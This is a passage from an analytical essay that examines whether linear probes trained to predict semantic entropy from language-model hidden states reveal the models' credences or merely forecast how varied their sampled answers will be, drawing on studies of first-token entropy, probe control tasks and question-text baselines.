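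They make two objections to going further. First, the attitudes may not be beliefs, because a probe could succeed equally well if the model had desires that happened to be stronger for true statements. Second, even a belief-like state may not be a credence, which pairs a proposition with a degree of confidence. The second objection applies more strongly to semantic entropy probes than to truth probes, because the labels used to train semantic entropy probes describe a whole question, not the truth of any one statement.

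Keeling and Street question whether a model's reports of its confidence, the frequencies of its answers and its token probabilities measure its credences. They set probes aside in this part of the paper, so their argument is not a direct objection to reading hidden states. But Kossen and colleagues calculate their labels from answer frequencies, so the argument does apply to those labels. If the frequencies don't track a model's credences, a probe could predict the labels perfectly and still reveal nothing about what the model believes.

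Their discussion of token probabilities is also relevant to semantic clustering. If someone asks a model whether David Fincher directed *Fight Club*, the probability of "Yes" doesn't include the probabilities of "sure" and "absolutely". One could add up the probabilities of all the words that mean yes, as semantic clustering does for whole answers.

Keeling and Street argue that adding synonyms still isn't enough, because a model can also express a degree of confidence in words, by replying "probably" or "unsure". There is no obvious way to combine a 12% probability of "probably" with a 70% probability of "Yes". Semantic entropy has a similar problem. A model that replied "I'm not sure" ten times would have a semantic entropy of 0, because all ten answers mean the same thing.

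### Herrmann and Levinstein's standards

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose looking for beliefs inside the model. They argue that a model's behaviour is a poor guide, partly because a model can't collect its winnings from a bet and may not care about money. Smolin and Wilder's results weaken this argument for recent models, whose responses to hypothetical bets fit well with their other judgments. Herrmann and Levinstein also argue that researchers can read and change every number inside an open model, which they can't do with a person, and this reason for looking inside still holds.

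"Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs" proposes four criteria for calling an internal representation belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each to a greater or lesser degree. The criteria were written for representations of truth, so applying them to semantic entropy takes some adaptation.

Accuracy requires the beliefs a probe extracts to be mostly true on questions where the model ought to know the answer. For credences, Herrmann and Levinstein require a good score under a strictly proper scoring rule, which is one where people expect the highest score when they state their real credence. One such rule gives a stated credence of $x$ a score of $1-(1-x)^2$ if the claim is true and $1-x^2$ if it is false. Someone whose real credence is 0.7 expects a score of 0.79 for stating 0.7, 0.75 for stating 0.5 and 0.70 for stating 1.

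AUROC can't replace such a rule because it depends only on the order of the scores. A semantic entropy probe also gives no probability for any claim about the Olympics, so there is nothing to compare with the facts. To test for credences about the host city, researchers would have to extract a probability for each candidate city and score those probabilities against the actual host.

A probe can have high accuracy without detecting what it is meant to detect. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein re-examined truth probes built by other researchers. On a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% when Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". The probes had picked up something that matched truth only on the original sentences. The yes-no questions in BioASQ suggest that a semantic entropy probe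 can fail in the same way.

Coherent credences obey the laws of probability, stay the same when the wording changes and extend to combinations of claims. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites Freedman and Toni's finding that models' reported credences break basic laws of probability. That counts against the reports, but a model's internal state could be more coherent than what the model says about it.

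Semantic entropy should be consistent across logically related sentences and questions. If a model calls "St. Louis hosted the 1904 Games" true in seven runs out of ten, it should call the negated sentence true in three. Both splits have an entropy of 0.61 nats, so a probe should give the two sentences about the same score. A question that asks for the hosts of both the 1904 and 1908 Games should have at least as much entropy as a question about either one alone, and no more than the sum of the two. Kossen and colleagues report no tests of this kind.

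A probe could pass the negation test even if the model's credences were incoherent. Suppose the model calls a claim true seven times out of ten and also calls its negation true seven times out of ten. The two entropies match exactly, but the credences add up to 1.4 instead of 1. Detecting this requires the probabilities of particular answers, which a semantic entropy probe does not extract. *Beyond Tokens* gives a first hint that hidden states carry such information.

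Uniformity means that the same method of reading the representation should work across subjects. For truth, Herrmann and Levinstein cite some weak evidence against uniformity: Marks and Tegmark (2023) found that the direction separating true from false hidden states seemed to differ between positive and negative statements about cities. For semantic entropy, the best evidence is Kossen and colleagues' finding that the probes still detect wrong answers on question sets absent from their training. This doesn't show how well the probes predict entropy on unfamiliar questions, and all four question sets ask for short facts. A stronger test would train a probe on trivia and use it, unchanged, to predict measured entropy on arithmetic or legal questions.

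Failing such a test would not rule out an internal state of uncertainty. Herrmann and Levinstein include uniformity mainly for practical reasons and accept that a model could track truth in a more piecemeal way. In that case, there would be no single representation for a probe to find.

Use requires the model to draw on the representation, in a way that suits a belief, when it produces its output. Researchers can test this with interventions. Marks and Tegmark asked models to judge whether statements were true and altered the hidden states along the direction that seemed to encode truth. If such changes systematically worsen a model's judgments, that is evidence that the model relies on the representation. Fitting a probe can't provide this evidence because it leaves the model's computation unchanged.

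Interventions could also help to show whether a model's internal state of uncertainty can be wrong. Herrmann and Levinstein discuss a condition from Harding (2023), that a representation must be capable of being wrong. They find it redundant for truth, since a model can mark a false claim as true. The condition is harder to check for uncertainty. When a probe predicts high entropy and all ten answers agree, the mistake could lie in the probe, the small sample or the model's own state, and the probe's score alone can't show which.

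An experiment that changes the model's uncertainty has to measure more than how much its answers vary. The last layers feed directly into the token probabilities, so many changes there will make answers more or less varied, whether or not the model has any credences. If the altered state works like a credence, raising the model's uncertainty should also make it more likely to hedge, to look up the host city or to refuse a bet on St. Louis that it would otherwise have taken.

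## The case that the probes only forecast the spread of samples

A probe could predict semantic entropy even if the model were not uncertain about anything. The model's weights and prompt determine how much its answers will vary, and a classifier with enough labelled examples can learn to predict that variation from the hidden state.

### Why the information must be present

A model's answers to a prompt vary only because the program samples tokens at random. The prompt, weights and sampling settings therefore determine the probability of every possible answer. Together with a rule for grouping answers by meaning, they also determine the probability of each semantic cluster and the exact semantic entropy.

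Anyone with the weights and unlimited computing time could calculate the semantic entropy from the text of the question. The model's computation must therefore contain information about the spread of its answers, so finding that information is no surprise. Similarly, an engineer with an X-ray of a loaded die can predict how varied its rolls will be, because the position of the hidden weight determines how often each face comes up, even though the die has no opinion about the next roll.

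This argument doesn't establish where the information is or what form it takes. The model generates later tokens using hidden states at every position in the prompt, so no single position has to contain everything that affects the spread. The information could also be in a form that a weighted sum can't extract. Suppose a hidden state contained only $d$, the logit for St. Louis minus the logit for Chicago. At $d = 4$ the model nearly always says St. Louis, at $d = -4$ it nearly always says Chicago, and the entropy is 0.09 nats in both cases. At $d = 0$ the entropy is 0.69 nats. A linear probe's score can only rise or only fall as $d$ increases, so it can't be higher at $d = 0$ than at both ends. With equal numbers of questions at the two ends, the probe's AUROC would be 0.5.

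Linear probes can predict semantic entropy from the hidden state at a single position, so that state must contain some quantity that tends to rise with the spread of sampled answers, whichever answer is most likely. This quantity need not be a state of uncertainty.

### First-token entropy

One simple candidate for this quantity is first-token entropy, the entropy of the probabilities for the first answer token. The final layer's hidden state at the last prompt token determines those probabilities, and therefore their entropy.

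Suppose the model answers the Olympics question with only a city name, and the first token is "St" with probability 0.7, "Chicago" with probability 0.2 and "Paris" with probability 0.1. The first-token entropy is 0.80 nats, the same as the semantic entropy. A probe could then predict the semantic entropy by detecting how evenly probability is spread across the possible next tokens.

Now suppose the model writes full sentences that begin "The 1904 Summer Olympics took place in". If every answer opens with "The", the first-token entropy is zero. If some other opening has a 2% chance, the first-token entropy is about 0.1 nats. The semantic entropy is still 0.80, because the model's answers name the same three cities as often as before.

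A standard identity shows when the two entropies differ:

$$H(\text{meaning}) - H(\text{first token}) = H(\text{meaning} \mid \text{first token}) - H(\text{first token} \mid \text{meaning})$$

The term $H(\text{meaning} \mid \text{first token})$ is the average entropy over meanings that remains once the first token is known. The term $H(\text{first token} \mid \text{meaning})$ is the average entropy of the first token among answers that mean the same thing. Four cases, including Kuhn and colleagues' example about the capital of France, show the effect of each term.

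| Answers | First-token entropy | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| "St. Louis" 0.7, "Chicago" 0.2, "Paris" 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| The same cities in sentences that open with "The" | 0 | 0.80 |
| "New York" 0.5, "New Orleans" 0.5 | 0 | 0.69 |
| "Paris" 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4, "London" 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.33 |

Sampling settings can also make the semantic entropy of the sampled answers differ from the entropy of the model's first-token distribution. If the cities' probabilities were 0.71, 0.20 and 0.09, a top-p setting of 0.9 would discard Paris, the least likely city. The semantic entropy would then be 0.53 nats, while the entropy of the full first-token distribution would be 0.78. A fair comparison would apply the same settings to both.

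Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, measured how closely first-token entropy follows agreement among samples. They used three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and 1,000 short-answer questions each from TriviaQA and PopQA. For each question, they calculated the entropy of the 100 most probable tokens at the start of the answer, skipping spaces, punctuation and prefixes such as "Answer:". They also sampled ten answers and measured the share that meant the same as the greedy answer.

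The first-token measure separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.820, compared with 0.793 for agreement among samples. The advantage was statistically significant in three of the six combinations of model and question set, so Gabriel and Wang claim only that the first-token measure matches sample agreement while using less computation. Combining the two raised the AUROC by just 0.021 on average.

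The correlation between first-token confidence and agreement among samples ranged from 0.54 to 0.76. If both measures followed bell curves, first-token confidence would separate the more consistent half of the questions from the less consistent half with an AUROC of about 0.75 to 0.86. Semantic entropy probes reach a similar range, 0.7 to 0.95, on short answers. The comparison is rough because the models, sampling temperature and measure of agreement differ, but it suggests that much of the probes' success on short answers could come from next-token probabilities.

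A direct test would calculate first-token entropy for the probe's own test questions, score it on the same high and low labels, and check how much the probe adds. None of the studies discussed here has run this test. Kossen and colleagues compared their probes with several other methods, including the average token log-probability over ten full answers and over a single one, but only for detecting wrong answers. Shi and colleagues averaged token entropy over every position in a run, which mixes the first token with the rest. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) uses token-level entropy and semantic entropy as baselines, but for finding invented names in long text. Gabriel and Wang did not test semantic entropy probes.

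### Why long answers are a harder test

When a model answers in full sentences, the first token is often little help in predicting which city it will name. *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (2025) reports that, of the signals it tests, entropy is the best at marking the first token of a hallucinated span and is less useful later in the span. This makes sense if the model is choosing between cities, because once it has produced the first part of "Chicago", the rest of the name follows almost automatically. In a full-sentence answer, the informative entropy would appear where the city's name begins, several tokens after the opening "The".

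A probe at the token before generation can't directly read the entropy that arises later in the answer. Yet Kossen and colleagues' probes predicted semantic entropy well from this position, even when the answers were full sentences. If the first token is as weakly related to the rest of the answer as they suggest, the probes must rely on something other than first-token entropy.

The model's structure offers one reason why the AUROC for long answers peaks more often in intermediate layers. The model uses the final layer's output at a given position only to choose the next token, and draws on the layers below when it processes later positions. Any information about the city that it prepares early and uses several tokens later must therefore be available before the final layer.

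The long-answer result is the best evidence against the simplest deflationary explanation, but it isn't conclusive. A model might write "St. Louis hosted the Games" when one answer dominates and begin with "The 1904 Summer Olympics" when several are likely, so the first token would predict the spread even though "The" names no city. Kossen and colleagues don't report a check for this, though it could easily be done by scoring the probe only on questions where all ten sampled answers begin with the same token. If the probe still separated high entropy from low, the first token would be a poor explanation.

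### Reading later tokens from one hidden state

Even if first-token entropy can't explain the long-answer result, the probe may still be forecasting text. In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) showed that a single hidden state in GPT-J-6B, a 28-layer model, can reveal tokens beyond the next one. In one example, the model continues the prompt "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York". They asked whether the hidden state at "in" already contains information about "York", which the model produces only after "New".

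Their most successful method copied the hidden state into a second run of the model with an unrelated prompt, a sequence of ten vectors trained to bring out information about later tokens. The method predicted the token after the next one with over 48% accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a baseline that used pairs of adjacent tokens. The test covered only places where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which probably made the task easier.

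The results by layer resemble those for semantic entropy. Accuracy was highest at the last layer for the immediate next token and in the middle layers for later tokens. Kossen and colleagues cite this work and say their own success at predicting semantic entropy before generation is in line with it.

Pal and colleagues also found that their method was more accurate when the model was more confident about the next token. It predicted the following token correctly 26% of the time when the model gave its preferred next token a probability below 30%, and 95% of the time when that probability was above 90%. Hidden states therefore seem to contain more information about later text when the model's predictions are concentrated on one continuation. A semantic entropy probe might detect this difference and use it to forecast the spread of samples.

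This explanation is limited because a linear method couldn't access most of the information about later tokens in *Future Lens*. At layer 14, when the last token of the context had at least four characters, two linear models predicted the token after the next with about 24% accuracy, while the trained prompt reached 52%. A semantic entropy probe is also linear, so it can't rely on everything that *Future Lens* recovered. However, its task is easier because it only has to tell a wide spread from a narrow one, without identifying any token.

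### What a probe can learn for itself

A probe learns from labels, so it may find a pattern in the hidden states that the model never uses as a measure of anything. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) describes such a case, where the task is to predict when a small model should pass a question to a larger one. The benefit of doing so depends partly on the larger model, which the small model never observes. A probe trained on internal representations still predicts the benefit substantially better than semantic entropy does, because questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other. The probe's success doesn't mean that the small model itself predicts what the larger one will do.

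Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, developed a way to measure how much a probe can learn without help from the property of interest. They trained probes to read parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from the internal vectors of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word a fixed random label, so "love" might always be label 12, whether it was a noun or a verb. A probe can succeed only by recognising words and memorising their labels.

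A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on random labels, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. The network's high accuracy on the real task is therefore weaker evidence about ELMo, since the network could learn arbitrary labels almost as well. This supports using a linear probe for semantic entropy, although the linear probe's 71.2% on random labels still reflects a lot of memorisation.

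Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, 97.2% against 96.6%, but its selectivity was higher on the second layer, 31.4 points against 26.0. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe did better on the first layer because words were easier to identify there. Similarly, a layer may have a high AUROC for semantic entropy just because some useful feature of the question is easy to find there.

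Control tasks do not transfer directly from words to questions. A probe can memorise a random label for each word in training and apply it when the word recurs in a new sentence. Questions in a test set are new, so if each one had its own random label, every probe would have an expected AUROC of 0.5. In *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, Belinkov (2021) makes the related point that control tasks suit properties of words, and that it is less clear how to apply them to whole sentences.

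*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shows one way round this problem. Its probes predict whether a hidden state copied from a model's written reasoning will help another run succeed. States from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe might learn only to recognise position. One control assigns each position a random label, which all states there share. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which preserves the success rate there but removes any other link between a state and its label. The average AUROC was higher on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, by 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, so the probes had learned more than position.

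For semantic entropy, the type of question could take the place of position. Suppose half the test questions ask for a year and 80% of them have high entropy, while the other half are yes-no questions and 20% of them have high entropy. A probe that detects only the type of question would have an AUROC of 0.80. Shuffling the labels within each type would leave that score unchanged. If the real probe scored 0.85, only about 0.05 of that would come from anything other than the type of question. Kossen and colleagues report no control of this kind.

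Researchers disagree about what control tasks measure. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that fixed random labels produce a trivial task unlike natural language, for which the best model just memorises. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that random labels isolate the probe's own learning, because its method scored 74.48% on a control task even though other tests suggested it was highly selective. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring the length of the shortest message that could convey the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. This length reflects both the probe's accuracy and the effort needed to achieve it.

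Despite these disputes, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents control tasks as a baseline for probes and treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the target property. That inference is too strong for semantic entropy. High selectivity would make memorisation unlikely, but the probe could still be reading something correlated with the spread of samples, such as the odds of the first token.

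Belinkov describes an experiment that gives more direct evidence about what a model computes. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained models on data in which every example had the same value for some linguistic property, so the property was of no use in the task. Probes could sometimes still read the property from the models' internal vectors, which shows that a property can be readable even if it serves no purpose in the task a model learned. The method can't easily be adapted to semantic entropy, which depends on the model and can't be held constant by choosing the data.

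Belinkov also recommends comparing a probe with lower and upper bounds. For semantic entropy, one lower bound would be a probe trained on a version of the language model with random weights, using labels from the real model. In Hewitt and Liang's experiment, a linear probe scored 96.3% on parts of speech even when the layers that combine information from different words were untrained. An upper bound could be how well the entropy of ten more sampled answers to each question predicts the original labels. This bound would probably be below 1 because the labels are noisy, and a probe that scored close to the bound would have little room to improve.

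Pishehvar and colleagues recommend a baseline that uses only the difficulty of the question. On a synthetic arithmetic test, they calculated difficulty from the number of digits and operations, without running any model, and it predicted mistakes almost exactly as well as sampled semantic entropy did. On GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems, semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.871 and clearly beat a difficulty score based on the number of steps in the reference solution. Question difficulty therefore doesn't always explain a good result, but a high AUROC alone isn't enough to tell whether it does in a given case.

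Interventions are needed to test whether the model uses the information the probe detects, because these controls and the bounds can't show this. Even the experiment in which Kossen and colleagues added a helpful passage to the prompt doesn't decide between the two interpretations. The passage made the model's answers more consistent, so any good forecast of their spread should have fallen too.

### Can a forecast be part of confidence?

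Someone who thinks the model has a state of uncertainty can accept most of this and still object to the word "only". Kossen and colleagues start from the idea that a model that knows an answer will give it consistently. If consistency is part of confidence, then a state that determines how consistent the answers will be is compatible with confidence and may be part of it.

Human confidence is also linked to how consistently a person would answer. Someone who is sure that St. Louis hosted the 1904 Olympics expects to give the same answer tomorrow, while someone who is guessing may not. On a dispositional account, such tendencies are part of a credence, so a probe that forecasts them would be forecasting part of a credence.

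The difficulty is that the probe makes the forecast, not the language model. Researchers fit the probe's weights outside the model, and the model doesn't receive its score. A person who expects to waver can act on that expectation by saying "I think" or looking the answer up. The models that Kadavath and colleagues trained to estimate P(IK), the probability that they know the answer, come closer to having such an expectation because they produce the estimate themselves. For a semantic entropy probe to reveal a similar expectation, the information it reads from the hidden state would have to guide what the model does.

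Predicting the spread of answers is not enough to show that a language model has a credence. A loaded die's hidden weight determines how varied its rolls will be, but it has no other effect on what the die does. A language model would differ from the die if the state that makes its answers vary also had the other effects of a credence. The forecasting account would then be correct but incomplete, because it would describe only one of that state's effects.

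## Does the probe read the model's knowledge or the kind of question?

Some kinds of question get varied answers from almost any model. A question about when a minor actor was born has dozens of plausible answers, while a question that begins with "Is" usually has two. A semantic entropy probe could learn to recognise the kind of question and score well without detecting what a particular model knows.

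### Yes-no questions in BioASQ

Kossen and colleagues' Llama-2-7B probes probably score so highly on BioASQ because they detect yes-no questions, as the researchers suspected. BioASQ is the only one of their four question sets with a significant number of these questions. The scores are high even in early layers, both before and after the answer, which is suspicious because a model needs several layers to retrieve a fact, while the form of a question can be detected almost immediately.

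Yes-no questions limit how high semantic entropy can go. Ten answers that mean either yes or no have an entropy of at most 0.69 nats, while ten answers to an open question can reach 2.30. If the threshold between high and low is above 0.69, every yes-no question gets the low label, even when five of the answers are yes and five are no.

Suppose a set has 30 yes-no questions, all with low entropy, and 70 open questions, of which 60 have high entropy. A probe that only detected whether a question was yes-no would predict high entropy with an AUROC of 0.88. This shortcut works best for a weak model, whose answers to most open questions vary in meaning. If a stronger model had high entropy on only 30 of the 70 open questions, the same probe would have an AUROC of 0.71. Llama-2-7B is fairly weak and answered 43.3% of BioASQ questions correctly.

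Scoring the probe on the open questions alone would show how much of its success depends on this shortcut. Kossen and colleagues don't report that score.

### Adding a passage that contains the answer

They ran an experiment that kept the questions the same but changed the information given to the model. Each TriviaQA question comes with a passage that makes the answer easy to find. The team normally leaves the passage out, but here they placed it before the question and applied a probe trained without passages. Llama-2-7B's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50 nats. The probe's estimates of the probability of high entropy clustered around 0.9 without the passage and shifted downwards when it was added.

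A probe that detected only the kind of question would have given the same estimate both times, so the result is evidence against the simplest form of the worry, at least on TriviaQA.

The experiment used the hidden state at the second-last token, so it did not test prediction before generation. By that point the model has written its answer, often by copying a phrase from the passage, and the hidden state may reflect the copying. Repeating the test at the token before generation would not require sampling more answers.

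The 26% is also puzzling, because the paper's appendix gives 64.8% for the same model on the same question set, also with short answers. Kossen and colleagues do not explain the difference. A change in the prompt may have caused it, since longer answers score lower on their word-overlap measure. But an average entropy of 1.84 nats is consistent with a model that does poorly on these questions, because it implies more than six different meanings in every ten answers. The experiment thus compares a very wide spread of meanings with a narrow one, and a probe could detect that difference while missing smaller ones.

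A stricter analysis would check individual questions. If the probe reads the model's knowledge, its estimate should fall sharply where the passage makes widely varying answers consistent, and hardly at all where the answers were already consistent. The effect of passages also varies between question sets. *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG* (2026) took questions that three newer models answered correctly both with and without relevant documents, and compared the average log-probability of the answers' tokens in the two conditions. The difference was significant for all three models on TriviaQA and StrategyQA, but for only one of the six combinations of model and dataset on NQ and PopQA.

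The probe might also respond to the mere presence of a passage. Its training examples contained no passages, so a long block of text before the question could shift the hidden state in a way that lowers the probe's estimate, whatever the text is about. One test would be to put a passage about photosynthesis, of the same length as the helpful one, before the question about the 1904 Olympics. If the estimate fell as far as it does with the helpful passage, while the model's answers stayed as varied as they are without a passage, the probe would be responding to the presence of a passage. Kossen and colleagues report no such control.

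Anyone who tests a probe by adding irrelevant text to the prompt would have to measure semantic entropy again, because such text can make answers more varied. *Prompting the Unknown* (2024) inserted arbitrary sentences from SQuAD into its prompts and found that the uncertainty of the responses rose. *URAG* (2026) tested systems that look up documents before answering, and added ten random documents to the ten each system had retrieved. Accuracy and certainty fell strongly for most systems on two of three tasks. There was no such effect on the third task, which the underlying model already did well.

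This side effect would make the control more informative. If an irrelevant passage raises entropy, a good probe's estimate should rise, while the estimate of a probe that only detects passages should fall. The test would need questions that start with low entropy, because an estimate already near 0.9 has little room to rise.

### Transfer to new question sets

A shortcut that works on one question set may fail on another. To test transfer, Kossen and colleagues trained each probe on one set, scored it on the others, and averaged the results. They compared the entropy probes with accuracy probes trained on the same sets, measuring how well each kind detected wrong answers. The table gives the entropy probes' lead in AUROC points, each equal to 0.01.

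| Model | Answers | Lead on new question sets | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Short | 10.5 | 3.5 |
| Phi-3 Mini | Short | 9.9 | 2.9 |
| Llama-2-7B | Short | 7.7 | 1.3 |
| Llama-2-70B | Short | 7.9 | 3.0 |
| Llama-2-70B | Long | 2.2 | 0.4 |
| Llama-3-70B | Long | 6.2 | 1.9 |

On familiar questions, entropy and accuracy probes performed about equally, with average differences between −2.0 and 2.8 points. The entropy probes' advantage therefore appears mainly on unfamiliar questions, as we would expect if accuracy probes relied more on cues specific to one question set.

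Broader cues can still transfer, because all four sets consist of factual questions, and in each set obscure subjects tend to produce both scattered and wrong answers. The lead was particularly large on BioASQ, where question type may again have helped. Yes-no questions get less varied answers and are easier to guess correctly, so a probe that recognises questions with few possible answers would detect wrong answers there too. This is speculative, since the other three sets contain few yes-no questions to learn from.

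The size of the lead also depends on how good the accuracy probes are. Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, trained a simpler kind that transfers well between many factual question sets. They took the hidden state at the question's last token, before any answer, in six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each model then answered at temperature 0, and the researchers averaged the hidden states for right and wrong answers separately:

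$$w = \mu_{\text{right}} - \mu_{\text{wrong}}, \qquad \text{score}(h) = \frac{(h - \mu) \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

Here $\mu$ is the midpoint between the two averages. A question gets a high score if its hidden state lies towards the average for right answers. This method has no weights to tune, so it is less prone to overfitting the training set.

As a baseline, the team trained a logistic regression on an embedding of each question, a vector of 3,072 numbers that a separate OpenAI model computes from the text. This classifier does not use the hidden states of the model whose success it predicts. The team trained both this classifier and the probe on TriviaQA. The table shows the lowest and highest AUROCs across the six models.

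| Test questions | Hidden state | Question text only |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, new questions | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 |
| GSM8K | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 |

On TriviaQA itself, a more flexible text-only classifier, built from decision trees, reached an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.90 and beat the hidden-state probe for every model. A high AUROC on familiar questions is therefore poor evidence that a probe reads anything specific to the model.

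On the next four sets, the hidden state did better than the logistic regression in 23 of 24 comparisons, all but Qwen 2.5 7B on Olympic medals. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that hidden states contain a transferable signal of competence that the question's text lacks. The results are better evidence that the signal transfers than that the text lacks it. A hidden state also represents the question, and it may represent properties such as fame in a form that transfers better than the OpenAI embedding's.

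Some of their own examples fit this interpretation. Among the birth years that Mistral-7B got right, Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein had the highest scores, and two less famous people, the British actor Jim Carter and the American film-maker David Keith, had the lowest. The model may have been less sure about Carter and Keith, or guessed correctly, but the examples don't show that the score measures knowledge separately from fame.

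Some models also replied "I don't know" to some questions, although the prompt pressed them for an answer. Those questions scored lower than questions with ordinary wrong answers. The training labels counted both as wrong, so the labels alone would not explain the difference. The researchers take this as a sign that the direction $w$ also captures confidence, although a cue such as the question's obscurity could produce the same pattern.

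The TriviaQA direction did not transfer to GSM8K. A classifier trained on TriviaQA was about 50% accurate there, close to guessing, while one trained on GSM8K itself reached 65% to 67%, so the hidden states held some useful information in a different direction. Medals were also difficult, and only the 70-billion-parameter model exceeded 0.70. The directions learned from the smaller sets were mostly at right angles to one another, except those for cities and notable people. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suspect that some directions capture cues specific to one set instead of correctness itself.

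Entropy probes might lose some of their lead over accuracy probes if the accuracy probes were built the way Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues built theirs. Kossen and colleagues averaged results over accuracy probes trained on each of their datasets, including narrow ones such as BioASQ, and fitted thousands of weights to 2,000 examples. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues got their best transfer from TriviaQA, which covers many subjects, and 2,560 examples were enough to match the full training set of more than 48,000. A fair test would use the averaging method and the same questions for both kinds of probe.

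### Predicting from the question's text

Kossen and colleagues did not compare their probes with a text-only baseline, but other researchers have built several such baselines for predicting whether a model will answer correctly. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, used sBERT, a model that converts a sentence into a vector. It has only 22.7 million parameters, so it can store few facts. If a classifier can use sBERT's vectors to predict which questions Llama-3-8B will answer correctly, the classifier is probably relying on the kind of question.

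A probe could use a question's subject as a shortcut, since a model may be good at science and bad at history. It could also use the question's form, because guessing gets a two-choice question right half the time. Seo and colleagues removed two-choice questions from some sets and took the training and test questions from different subjects in others. They then compared the text-only classifier with a small neural network trained on Llama's hidden states.

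| Question set | Version | Text only | Hidden state | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | Original | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.06 |
| ParaRel | Different subjects | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.13 |
| Mintaka | Original | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.10 |
| Mintaka | No two-choice questions, different subjects | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.11 |
| HotpotQA | Original | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.12 |
| HotpotQA | No two-choice questions | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.18 |
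| Explain | Original | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| Explain | Different subjects | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.07 |

Much of the hidden-state probe's success on ParaRel came from recognising subjects, and its AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.70 when that advantage was removed. The probe still outperformed prediction from the text in every comparison, which Seo and colleagues attribute to information about the model itself. On Explain, which asks for long answers, that lead shrank to 0.07.

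Subtracting one AUROC from another is a rough way to separate the two sources, because a strong baseline leaves less room for improvement. The difference may also overstate Llama's self-knowledge, because its hidden states could raise the probe's score just by representing the question better than sBERT does. On the revised versions of ParaRel, Mintaka and HotpotQA, Llama's first-token probabilities alone slightly beat the probe when the prompt asked for a one-word answer.

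*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found an even smaller difference. Hidden states improved the prediction of correctness by about three percentage points or less over features of the prompt, including the question's category. This gain is within the variation between test runs. The paper also argues that a model must encode its own decision to refuse but need not represent whether its answer is true. Semantic entropy is closer to refusal than to correctness, so hidden states might have a larger advantage over a text-only baseline when the target is entropy.

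A text classifier is also a weak baseline. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) used hidden states to predict how sensitive a model is to shortcuts in physics problems. The probe's AUROC was 0.11 higher than a word-frequency classifier's, but only 0.033 higher than a fitted entropy baseline's. With 135 problem families, the 95% interval for the difference from the entropy baseline ran from −0.074 to 0.141, so the probe may have had no advantage over entropy.

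*FactCheckmate* (2024), by contrast, concludes that its classifier succeeds because of the hidden states, not the difficulty of the questions. It reports accuracies close to 50% when checking whether the classifier favours certain types of question. The conclusion may hold for the paper's own data, but the text-only scores on ParaRel and TriviaQA show that it doesn't hold in general.

Correctness labels can count right answers as wrong. Seo and colleagues mention a question about Daniel Bernoulli's field for which the data set accepts only "physics". Semantic entropy labels avoid this problem, but a model that answers "physics" in some runs and "mathematics" in others would still have high entropy, even if it were confident that both are right. A probe could therefore learn to recognise questions with several correct answers.

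### Predicting from another model's hidden states

Comparing answers to the same question removes differences between questions. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) did this for correctness. Across different questions, hidden states from early in a model's reasoning predicted correctness little better than question difficulty alone, but they could still separate a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. This comparison doesn't work for semantic entropy, because all of a model's answers to a question share one value. Researchers can instead compare different models on the same question.

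In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's own hidden states predict its correctness better than another model's do. They gave the same questions to Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and later added Qwen-3-32B. They used a linear probe on one model's hidden state at the end of the question to predict whether another model would answer correctly.

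On complete sets of factual questions, using a model's own hidden states instead of another model's gave no reliable advantage in predicting correctness for Llama or either Qwen model. For Gemma, it raised AUROC by about 0.02. But Gemma's hidden states were usually also the best outside source for predicting the other models' correctness, so its advantage probably came from a better general description of the questions.

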